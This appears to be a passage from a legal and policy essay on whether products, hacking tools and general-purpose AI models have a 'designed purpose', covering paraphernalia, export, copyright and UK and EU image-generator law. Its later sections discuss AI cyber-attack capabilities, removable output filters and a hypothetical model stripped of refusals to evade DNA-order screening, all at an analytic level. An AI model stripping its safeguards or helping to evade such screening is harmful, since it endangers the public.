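Some of these resemble the evidence of intended consumption under the Analogue Act. Items traditionally intended for use with tobacco are exempt if people trade them in the normal lawful course of business.

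Lana Acty, who ran a shop in Iowa, challenged her conviction under the 1986 law. Police had seized pipes, scales, powders for diluting drugs and advertisements for "Coke Kits". She argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intent. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court disagreed and interpreted the phrase as referring to an item's likely use by customers in general. It kept the 1982 reading of "designed for use", and remarked that a bong, a type of water pipe, has only contrived uses apart from drug use, such as holding flowers.

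Under that ruling, the seller's state of mind does not determine whether an item is paraphernalia. To convict the seller, however, prosecutors must prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the item with drugs, though not that this was the seller's purpose. The justices reasoned that a shopkeeper's purpose is to sell goods, and that a seller who didn't care what customers did with a bong could escape conviction if the law required proof of that purpose.

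Razor blades, scales and mirrors are harder to classify because they have several uses. In a footnote, the Supreme Court explained that although razor blades in general are not designed for drugs, those in a particular store could be "primarily intended" for drug use because of how the store displayed and sold them. The Court did not decide how the law would apply to a legitimate merchant who sold only items with several uses.

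Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought a seller's intent should be enough to make an ordinary item paraphernalia. If a drugstore owner sells a customer a drinking straw and shows them how to take drugs with it, Scalia would treat that as selling paraphernalia. He argued that otherwise "primarily intended" would add nothing to "designed", and that several statutory factors, such as the seller's instructions, are evidence of the seller's intent.

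The majority replied that one customer's remark about making roach clips from paper clips cannot turn a box of paper clips into paraphernalia, because the test concerns customers generally. This reply works better against an extreme version of Scalia's view than against his own example, in which the seller teaches the illegal use. But the majority's approach at least gives different results for "designed" and "primarily intended", since display and instructions can make an item "primarily intended" for drug use even if nothing about its construction suggests that use.

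The saffron spoon is hard to classify under this law because the fifteen listed examples of paraphernalia include miniature spoons that hold a tenth of a cubic centimetre or less. The Court called the listed items paraphernalia in themselves, which suggests that the spice company's purpose wouldn't matter. The company could answer that the list only illustrates items "primarily intended or designed" for drugs. A supermarket that sold the spoons would also have a defence if it did not know that its customers were likely to use them with drugs.

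A common criticism is that likely use is too loose a standard. In *Tainted by drugs*, the journalist Jacob Sullum describes a dispute over the entertainer Tommy Chong's colourful glass pipes, which Chong considered art and the Justice Department considered paraphernalia. Sullum argues that in practice the prosecutor's judgment is what matters, regardless of any "For Tobacco Use Only" sign. In Acty's case, the Court answered that the examples, the evidence factors, the tobacco exemption and the knowledge requirement all limit arbitrary enforcement. These limits work best for listed items in a shop devoted to drug equipment. Sullum's criticism has more force for an ambiguous item in an ordinary shop, because the statute does not assign weights to the eight factors.

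### "Specially designed" exports

American export controls use an elaborate test that draws on features, use and the developer's state of mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires licences to export many listed products. Some entries on its list name a product, while others cover anything "specially designed" for a particular function or for use with a named product. The phrase caused disputes for years. In *United States v. Lachman*, a case about equipment exported to India, an appeals court refused to limit the phrase to equipment used solely for a particular purpose, although American negotiators had described it that way to allies in 1975.

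The current definition of "specially designed" is in section 772.1 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took effect in October 2013, and exporters need it only when a list entry uses the phrase, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The first stage of the analysis brings in a wide range of items, and the second releases some of them.

An item can enter at the first stage in two ways. In one, described in BIS's *“Specially Designed” Decision Tool*, the item has, as a result of development, properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the performance or functions in the list entry. If an entry controls cameras specially designed to withstand intense radiation, a camera's radiation-resistant glass would be peculiarly responsible for that ability, but its ordinary power cable would not.

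The other test is much broader. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed product, so on its own it would cover every screw in a fighter jet. The State Department's separate rules for military goods take the same approach in *Specially designed*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations.

At the second stage, six exclusions release parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. In this summary, a "lightly controlled" product is one that the control lists do not name, or that the government controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. An item is not specially designed if any of these is true:

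1. The government has officially classified it under an entry that does not use the phrase, or as an item outside the list.
2. It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire, solder or similar minor item, whatever its shape.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item used in a lightly controlled product that is or was in production.
4. Its developer knew that it would be for use in both controlled and lightly controlled products.
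5. Its developer made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer knew that it would be for use only in lightly controlled products.

An exporter can apply for the official classification in the first exclusion, but the Commerce, Defense and State Departments must all agree to it, according to BIS. The last three exclusions depend on what the developer knew or intended. The exporter has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts, and cannot rely on a statement written years later.

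A hydraulic valve that fits a listed military aircraft is covered at the first stage because it is a part for use in that aircraft, even if airlines use it too. If an airliner already in production contains an equivalent valve, the third exclusion releases it. If no airliner uses one yet, the maker can rely on the fourth exclusion by presenting its early plans to sell the valve to both military and civil customers. If the maker has lost those plans and no other exclusion applies, the valve remains controlled, even though neither its design nor the maker's original purpose has changed.

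Many dual-use parts can therefore avoid control, but these exclusions don't apply to whole products. A camera with the special radiation-resistant glass still meets the definition even if most of its buyers are hospitals.

The law firm Steptoe objects that it is often unclear which properties make a product meet the criteria in a list entry. They are fairly easy to identify for the radiation camera, but in a complex machine dozens of properties may contribute to the controlled performance. Some exporters who commented on the draft also wanted the government to rely less on design intent and more on an item's unique characteristics.

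The main reply to Steptoe's objection is that the exclusions and the official classification procedure can settle many doubtful cases before export. Mondaq's *State, BIS Revise Proposed Definition of “Specially Designed”*, a law-firm commentary on the draft, urged exporters to test the proposed rules on real products and report where the rules controlled too much or too little. But the exclusions help mainly with parts and software. They don't cover complete products, to which Steptoe's objection also applies, though the makers of those products can still get an answer from an official ruling.

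### Programs for breaking into computers

A program that searches a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or otherwise supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to computers or interception of data. Countries may opt out of much of this duty. The accused must have acted intentionally and without right, and must have intended that someone use the program to commit one of those offences.

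Liability under Article 6 thus depends on both the program's design and the person's intent. A security company that makes attack software to test a client's network with the client's permission lacks the criminal intent. The article also expressly excludes liability for authorised testing and for protecting computer systems.

According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered two simpler rules. The first would have covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, but they expected this to create insurmountable problems of proof, because almost any attack tool has some lawful use. The second would have covered every program and relied entirely on intent, which they thought too broad. They compromised by covering programs designed "primarily" for crime, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools.

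Germany implemented the article in 2007 through section 202c of its criminal code, which punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or supplying programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The section does not include the word "primarily". Security specialists feared the law would make their ordinary tools illegal, and the head of a computer security company, a university teacher and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

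In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it found that the law did not make their work a crime. It interpreted "purpose" to require that someone had developed or modified the program intending it to be used for these crimes, and that this intention was objectively apparent. A program does not meet this test just because it is suitable for crime, or even particularly suitable. The court suggested that the intention could be apparent from the form of the program itself, or from distribution and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

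A test based on the developer's purpose protects dual-use tools more strongly than a test of majority use would. If a programmer writes a network scanner for administrators, and criminals later become its main users, the programmer's purpose has not changed. But a version that a criminal modifies specifically for break-ins can have a criminal purpose of its own.

The complainants also worked with genuine malicious software, which security companies need to study and test with. For these programs, the court relied on the offence's other requirement, that the person be preparing a crime. Someone who obtains malicious software only to test a system with its owner's permission does not meet that requirement.

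Critics object that the technical evidence is often ambiguous, because a tester and a criminal may write nearly identical code. A court may then have to infer the purpose from a website or product name, which a careful criminal can make look respectable. The German court in effect resolves uncertainty in the toolmaker's favour, since the prosecution must point to some outward sign of a criminal purpose. This reassures researchers, but it can let dangerous tools with bland descriptions escape the law. The court declined to hear the complaints, so its explanation gave the three complainants less formal protection than a judgment on the merits would have.

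### Copying technology

American courts face a similar problem in copyright cases when a company supplies something that its customers use to copy films or music. The courts usually decide whether the company must pay for its customers' infringement, rather than whether anyone may sell the product.

Film studios sued Sony because people were recording television programmes with its Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that merely distributing the recorders did not make Sony liable, because they were "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses", such as recording a broadcast to watch later (Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The test is what the machine can do, so lawful uses do not have to outnumber unlawful ones.

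*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) concerned companies that distributed free file-sharing software. An expert for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The companies would have lost easily under a test of majority use. The outcome under the *Sony* test was less clear, because 10% of a very large number of files is still a lot of lawful copying.

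Six justices addressed that point and split three to three. Justice Breyer noted that about 9% of recordings in the Betamax case were of programmes whose owners did not object, which was close to the 10% of files on the file-sharing network that were lawful. Justice Ginsburg considered the evidence of lawful use too weak.

The Court did not need to resolve this disagreement, because it unanimously held that a company that actively encourages infringement can be liable even if its product also has lawful uses. Grokster and the other defendant had promoted their software as a tool for infringement and sought former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for it. They had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. The justices treated these last two facts as supporting evidence that would not be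 sufficient alone.

The case against Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, raised the question of whether knowing about infringement is enough to make a company liable for it. Over about two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement by its subscribers. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. An appeals court upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement but ordered a new decision on damages.

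In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court and held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove the required intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

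Neither condition applied to Cox, because it had discouraged infringement and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. The notices would have covered less than 3% of its customers even if each had concerned a different subscriber, though some infringement would have gone undetected.

The second way of proving intent depends on what the service can do rather than on what its provider thought. American patent law has a similar rule for parts specially made or adapted for infringement, and it exempts ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses.

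Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's restrictions on liability. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept the older test of whether a provider made a material contribution, as well as other possible forms of liability. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa writes that the decision apparently rejected the lower courts' rule that knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

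The copyright owners objected that this would make part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act pointless. The Act protects providers who have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate cases, but providers hardly need this protection if they are not liable for serving known infringers. The majority answered that the Act creates defences, not new liability, and that under it, failing to qualify for protection does not count against a provider's other defences. The majority also argued that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's acts, it normally does so expressly.

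That is a sound reading of the text, but it leaves copyright owners little recourse against a provider that knows of widespread infringement and quietly profits from it. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warns that the rule may also be harder to apply than it looks. The disagreement between Breyer and Ginsburg over a 10% lawful share would still matter for a service that nobody had openly promoted for infringement.

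Cox was not held liable even though it knew some customers were infringing copyright, whereas knowledge of customers' likely use was enough to convict Acty. One reason is that Congress expressly made selling drug paraphernalia a crime, while the Copyright Act does not expressly make suppliers liable for their customers' infringement. The products also differed. Convicting Acty required that she knew customers in general were likely to use her goods with drugs, but most uses of an internet connection do not involve infringement.

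### The tests compared

The table separates the two paraphernalia laws because the village's marketing test and the federal test of likely use ask different questions.

| Law | Test | Main evidence | Things with lawful and unlawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphernalia: "designed for use" | Features designed by the manufacturer lead people to use it mainly with drugs | Construction, and testimony about normal use | Not covered if the main use is lawful |
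| Village law: "marketed for use" | The retailer deliberately markets it for drug use | Display, signs and nearby goods | Covered in a shop that markets them for drugs |
| Federal law: "primarily intended" | Customers in general are likely to use it with drugs | Eight statutory factors, including instructions, display and lawful uses | Covered if the circumstances of sale make drug use likely; unsettled for ordinary merchants |
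| Export control: "specially designed" | It has properties peculiarly responsible for a listed function, or is a part for a listed product, and no exclusion applies | Technical properties, equivalent items in production, and documents from development | Many parts and software released; no such exclusions for whole products |
| Hacking tools: Article 6 | Someone designed or adapted it primarily for computer crime, and the accused intends criminal use | The program's design and the accused's intent | Mostly not covered; authorised testing protected |
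| Hacking tools: German law | Someone developed or modified it for computer crime, with outward signs of that purpose, and the accused is preparing such a crime | The program's form, advertising and distribution, and the accused's plans | Not covered merely because they suit criminal use |
| Copyright: *Cox* | The provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it | Promotion of infringement, and the service's capacity for lawful use | No liability without inducement if lawful uses are substantial |

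## Whether a general-purpose model has a designed purpose

A law that restricts models by designed purpose faces an obvious objection, because R and models like it can do thousands of different things. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. An artefact's purpose is the use its maker designed it for.
2. Developers train general-purpose models on objectives that name no particular use.
3. So no particular use is a general-purpose model's designed purpose.

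This argument's first premise is too simple, and its second is true of only part of modern training. If the argument were right, a ban on models "designed for" cyberattacks could never apply to a general-purpose model.

### A thing can have several purposes

The first premise covers only the original maker. Someone else can later adapt a model for their own purpose, and under some drug paraphernalia laws, how a shop displays an item can matter as much as what the manufacturer intended.

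The premise also allows a thing to have more than one purpose. A manufacturer who adds a corkscrew to a pocketknife has designed the knife partly to open bottles, and adding twenty more tools does not change what the corkscrew is for. In a model, the same weights serve many tasks, so no visible part shows that the developer wanted a particular ability. Evidence of that has to come mostly from how the developer trained and sold the model.

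The number of purposes matters more if a law covers only things designed mainly for a forbidden use, as the Convention on Cybercrime does with programs designed "primarily" for crime. Suppose R's developer had deliberately trained it on 500 kinds of task, including breaking into computers. That would be one of R's purposes but hardly its primary one. The sceptic therefore has a much better case against a law limited to primary purposes than against one that only requires a forbidden use to be among the developer's aims.

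### What the training objective leaves out

A language model's training usually begins with predicting the next token in a large body of text. The developer adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula mentions no use, just as the second premise claims.

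A developer can use the same training objective on web text to get a general-purpose model and on protein sequences to get a model that is useful only for biology. The difference in what the models are for must therefore come from the data. A developer that collects most of the public web has not favored any one subject. If the same developer shows the model virology papers ten times as often as other text, it has chosen to emphasize virology, even though the objective is unchanged.

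The premise is weaker still for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase the average reward

J = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ,

where qᵢ is the share of tasks of type i and rᵢ is the model's average reward on them. If 20% of the tasks reward the model for taking control of a test computer, the objective does name a use. Someone also had to build the test computers and write a program to check whether each attack worked, which is difficult to do by accident.

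### Evidence from development and sale

Training data is often the earliest evidence of a model's purpose. The presence of dangerous material proves little by itself, because any large copy of the web contains some. Buying a specialised collection of such material, or training on it repeatedly, is stronger evidence of a dangerous purpose. A developer that filters the material out can cite that as evidence against such a purpose.

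Reinforcement learning tasks are usually better evidence of a model's designed purpose than training data, because each task specifies what counts as success. But a task can serve more than one purpose. A model rewarded for finding flaws in programs can help people repair those programs or attack them. Rewarding the model only when it uses a flaw to steal a file is stronger evidence that it was designed for attacks, though companies that test their clients' security also need that skill.

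Internal evaluations are easy to misread as evidence of a model's designed purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as tests of its autonomy and cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic tested for these abilities because they are dangerous, so the tests are not evidence that it designed the model to make weapons.

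A developer can use a test to detect a dangerous ability or to measure progress toward building it, and the scores look the same in both cases. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model that differ only in how well they break into computers. If it releases the more capable version because of that score, the ability to break in was a design goal. If it adds safeguards or delays the release, the test served as a warning. A regulator would need records of the decision to know how the developer used the test.

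Standing instructions to the model can be direct evidence of what a product is for. A chatbot instructed to help users undress people in photographs has an obvious purpose, whatever its underlying model was made for. Documentation is less reliable, because a developer can easily write terms of use that forbid an activity, just as sellers of synthetic drugs can label packets "not for human consumption". Such terms count for more if the developer enforces them.

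A model's price is usually weak evidence of its designed purpose, because developers commonly charge the same amount per token for a poem as for attack software. A price difference between two versions can be stronger evidence. If a company sells R for $10 per million tokens and a version of R fine-tuned on stolen banking credentials for $500, its customers are evidently paying for what the fine-tuning added.

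Much of this evidence is inside the company, so outsiders would need legal authority to demand it. Developers who expect such demands will also choose their words carefully. Training tasks and code are harder to disguise than a mission statement, because they still have to work.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

The sceptic's best cases are abilities that nobody aimed for. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a possible example. It calls Anthropic's model general-purpose but "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

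In one experiment, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another, models were run on about a thousand open-source projects and graded on the worst crash each could cause. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution in ten cases, and Opus 4.6 in none. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview separately and also found it more capable than earlier models.

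General improvement can produce a jump this large, though the jump may look like the result of special training. Moderate gains at each step of an attack can multiply into a large gain overall. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row and a model completes each with probability p. Its chance of completing all ten is p¹⁰. If p is 0.6, that chance is about 0.6%. If better general reasoning raises p to 0.95, the chance rises to about 60%.

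This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but does not confirm it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on the blog beren.io, suggests instead that explicit reinforcement learning produced the cyber skills. That is an outsider's suspicion, but neither the test scores nor the institute's evaluation can show which explanation is right. A list of the training tasks, with the number of times the developer used each, would do much to settle the question.

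According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary on a deeplearning.ai site, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. In the company's own account, Carlini and colleagues claimed only that it had not explicitly trained the model to write attacks. A developer could truthfully say that even if its general programming training included some security exercises. A law that relied on such statements would have to specify which of these two claims it required.

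Even if Mythos Preview's cyber skills were a complete surprise, similar skills in its successors would be less surprising. Developers now know that improving a model's general programming can also improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they can try to separate the two. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also less capable overall, so the comparison does not show how well the experiment worked.

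A developer that chooses not to reduce a dangerous ability has knowingly accepted it, but that is different from designing the model for it. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Cox*, where knowledge of customers' infringement did not prove an intent to promote it. A legislature that wants to hold developers responsible for abilities they foresee has to say so, because "designed" does not clearly cover those abilities.

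Mythos Preview also shows that a release can have a narrower purpose than the model itself. Anthropic first supplied it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and offered participants $100 million in credits. A court might conclude from the marketing and distribution that the product was for computer security, but it would find a general-purpose model if it looked at the design and believed Anthropic's account.

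### Intended purpose and generality in European law

The EU AI Act uses both purpose and generality, but for different things. An AI system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. That purpose helps determine whether the system is "high-risk". A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk because of its use, even if it is technically simple.

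The provider therefore has considerable control over the classification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, also describes intended purpose as something the provider determines. But the provider's advertising counts too, so a disclaimer in the manual will not help much if the sales page promotes the forbidden use.

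A model's purpose can change without any change to its weights. An employer might take a general chatbot, whose supplier never intended it for recruitment, and set it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The supplier is then no longer the provider of that specific system, though it may have to give the employer documents and technical help unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

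The Act, by contrast, defines a general-purpose AI *model* by the range of its abilities. The European Commission's guidelines use training compute and type of output as an initial test, but exclude models that turn out to be narrow. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if it performs well only at transcription and similar tasks. The developer's intention is not decisive. If a company set out to build a translator and the resulting model could also write software, answer medical questions and plan journeys, the model would meet the definition even if the company called it a translator.

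European law regulates a general-purpose model based on what it can do, and systems built on the model based partly on what their providers say they are for. It therefore does not need to identify a single purpose for the model.

### Purpose clauses in American proposals

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a December 2024 Senate bill, covered models above a compute threshold if they were either general-purpose or intended for use in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

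The intended-use condition mattered only for narrow models, because a general-purpose model above the compute threshold was covered anyway. A model for designing proteins could have qualified through its intended use only if it was very large, because even a model with a dangerous purpose had to meet the compute condition.

By contrast, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed reducing developers' duties for tools with a narrow purpose. Its 2024 model bill included a quick exemption for tools without major security risks, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation systems. The two proposals are compatible, because a narrow purpose may be either harmless or unusually dangerous. But if an exemption depends on how a developer describes a tool's purpose, the developer has an incentive to describe it favourably, so the official who grants the exemption also needs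 some evidence of what the model can do.

### Data type as a stand-in for purpose

President Biden's rescinded Executive Order 14110 avoided questions about intention by setting a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Few people would use that much computation on DNA and protein sequences unless they wanted a model for biology. A developer can also identify the type of data before training begins, and an inspector can confirm it from the records afterwards.

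The rule still identified only a field of use. Scientists train sequence models to design medicines and improve crops, and a developer with those aims would have had the same duty to report as one interested in dangerous viruses. Such breadth is tolerable in a rule that only requires reporting, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal ban.

The word "primarily" also created a way around the lower threshold. Suppose a developer uses 5×10^23 FLOP to train a model on biological sequences alone. The model is covered because it exceeds the 10^23 threshold. If the developer then uses another 6×10^23 FLOP to train it on ordinary text, sequences account for only about 45% of the 1.1×10^24 total. Measured by compute, the data is no longer primarily biological, so the threshold rises to 10^26 and the model is no longer covered, even though it has had just as much biological training as before.

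A drafter could close this gap by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences, whatever other data the developer added. Even then, data type can stand in for purpose only if the dangerous use requires data that few others want and inspectors can easily recognise.

### Grok and tools for sexual images

Legislators have had to address the purpose of general-purpose systems most directly in the case of sexual images. "Nudification" apps edit ordinary photographs to make the people in them appear naked, and their names and advertising often make that purpose clear. A general image editor may have the same capability, even though its maker sells it for uses ranging from holiday photographs to advertising.

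In early January 2026, the press reported that users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in little or no clothing. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot that can also write code and summarise the news. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, one peer argued in the House of Lords on 14 January that "the Grok incident" showed voluntary agreements were not enough.

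A test of designed purpose would have been hard to apply to Grok. Its image-editing features had many lawful uses, and users' ability to undress people with them does not prove that anyone built them for that purpose. Internal records or an advertised setting for sexual pictures of real people might have shown such an aim. Without such evidence, a prosecutor would have had to rely on the company's failure to stop a use it knew about, which is evidence that the company tolerated the use rather than designed for it. But a person whose photograph was altered suffered the same harm as if the user had gone to a nudification app.

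### The British offence for child abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026.

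"Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. Weights are information in electronic form, so the offence can apply to a fine-tuned model before anyone has built an app around it. It can also apply to a small adapter for an image model, because the adapter facilitates the creation of the images.

A general image model is probably outside the offence if its developer neither made nor adapted it to produce abuse images, because the ability to produce them is not enough. The section does not use the word "primarily", so a developer who deliberately included abuse images among a model's many uses could not rely on the other uses as a defence. But prosecutors would have to prove that the developer intended this use, and ordinary training on a wide range of pictures would not prove it.

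Members of the House of Lords noticed the gap while the Act was still a bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones warned that the bill did not address general-purpose models that people could manipulate into producing the same images, and mentioned Grok. He was supporting an amendment from Baroness Kidron that would have required providers to assess this risk, a duty that section 72 does not contain. The amendment's text, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), would have allowed a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

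The section's defences mostly help people other than the maker. Someone charged with possessing or supplying an image-generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A website that stores its users' files is not liable if it did not know that a file was an image-generator and removed it promptly once it knew. These rules matter for sites that host thousands of adapters made by strangers. A maker charged with adapting a model for abuse images has no such defence, which makes sense because the prosecution must already show what the maker adapted it for.

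### The British offence for nudification tools

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, a person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning realistic intimate pictures that someone has created or altered. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made, adapted or supplied the thing for that use.

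This removes the need to prove what the defendant was thinking. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the bill's human rights implications, describes the offence as one of strict liability. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or supplied the thing and that a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for this use. The developer of a nudification app therefore cannot escape liability by claiming that it meant the app for fashion design.

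The offence applies whether or not the people in the images consent, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took *all* reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Ministers argued that defendants should bear this burden because suppliers know what precautions they took. The defence also lets an app for consenting adults operate lawfully if it can check consent well enough.

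It is less certain whether a general image model falls under section 99 than whether it falls under section 72. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the responsible ministers wrote that the offence would capture all intimate image generators, including AI models and bots. But that does not settle which models are intimate image generators. "For use as" normally means more than "capable of use as", and a company that supplies a well-protected image editor for ordinary pictures should be safe.

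A case like Grok would be closer. Suppose the press reports every day that people are using a chatbot to undress strangers in images, and its supplier keeps the feature available without effective controls. The supplier can say that it offers the chatbot for general use. A prosecutor can reply that the section does not require a sole or main use, and that public knowledge of the misuse is part of "all the circumstances". The prosecutor's argument gets stronger the longer the supplier does nothing. The offence came into force in June, so no company can be punished under it for what it did in January.

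### The European ban on systems without adequate safeguards

The European ban explicitly addresses general systems. The Commission's original proposal did not contain the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban aimed at nudification apps and child abuse material in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

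The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market in either of two cases. One is that producing the material is the system's intended purpose, which covers a typical nudification app. The other requires no forbidden purpose, but all of the following must be true:

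- the system's design, training, abilities or user features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general image system can fall under the ban, but not merely because it is able to generate forbidden images. The European Union explains in the regulation's recitals that the ban should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate or manipulate images. It mentions possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards should match the state of the art and be reasonable for the system.

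If the press accounts of Grok in January were accurate, a system that behaved the same way after 2 December would probably be illegal. After so much publicity, the outcome would be easy to foresee, users could produce it with an ordinary request, and the widespread results would suggest that the safeguards were inadequate. The provider's purpose would not matter. An effective filter and a quick response to reports could make the system lawful without changing its image model.

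The regulation does not set a rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible". Suppose a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail, but someone who runs a script 2,000 times has a chance of

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86

of getting at least one image. A regulator could call this reproducible because persistence usually works, or call the safeguards adequate because they stop 99.9% of attempts. The provider's response to the repeated requests may decide the case, since a service that allows 2,000 of them without blocking the account has missed an obvious warning.

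The ban may not cover openly published model weights, because it applies to AI *systems*, and under the AI Act a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. An app that runs the weights is covered. If the publisher supplies a complete program with a filter that anyone can switch off by deleting one line, doing so is hardly a significant technical modification, though retraining the model on new images might be. Publishers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the recitals allow for this by making the required corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system.

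Users break the ban only if their purpose in using a system is to generate forbidden material. Someone who draws landscapes using an image generator with poor safeguards does not break it, even though the generator's provider does.

The table shows how these laws apply to four products, assuming that any fine-tune or app in the second and third rows is for the material the law in question forbids.

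| Product | UK child abuse image offence | UK nudification offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image model, released as weights for ordinary use | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered until it is part of a system |
| Fine-tune or adapter for the forbidden images | Covered | Covered | Covered once it is part of a system |
| App for the forbidden images, built on an unchanged general model | Probably covered, as a service made for that use | Covered, unless the supplier proves it took all reasonable steps | Covered by intended purpose |
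| General chatbot that produces the images when users ask | Probably not covered | Arguable if the misuse is well known and the supplier does little | Covered if the outcome is reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate |

The same weights can appear in the first, third and fourth rows. The results differ because people have put the weights into different products, with different instructions, safeguards and advertising.

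### The purposes of B and F

B's maker fine-tuned R on virology papers. This choice of data is good evidence that helping with virology is one of B's designed purposes, whatever purposes R had. B can still translate contracts and write software, so it is a general-purpose model with a particular designed purpose, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion.

But virology is a lawful subject, and most people who study viruses want to prevent or treat disease. The papers alone don't show that the maker designed B to help with weapons, so a prosecutor would want to know what else the maker did. Rewarding B for correct diagnoses and selling it to hospitals would suggest a medical purpose. Rewarding B for finding ways around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and removing R's refusals of dangerous requests, would suggest a harmful one. Even then, a laboratory that tests those checks for the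 suppliers might train a model in much the same way, so it would still matter who the customers were and what the maker planned.

F is an unchanged copy of R, sold with instructions and advertising for a forbidden use. Nobody made or adapted F's weights for that use. If F's seller could change the *model's* designed purpose, every identical copy of R would have the new purpose too, including copies in hospitals and schools. It makes more sense to say that the seller has made a product with a forbidden purpose from a model without one.

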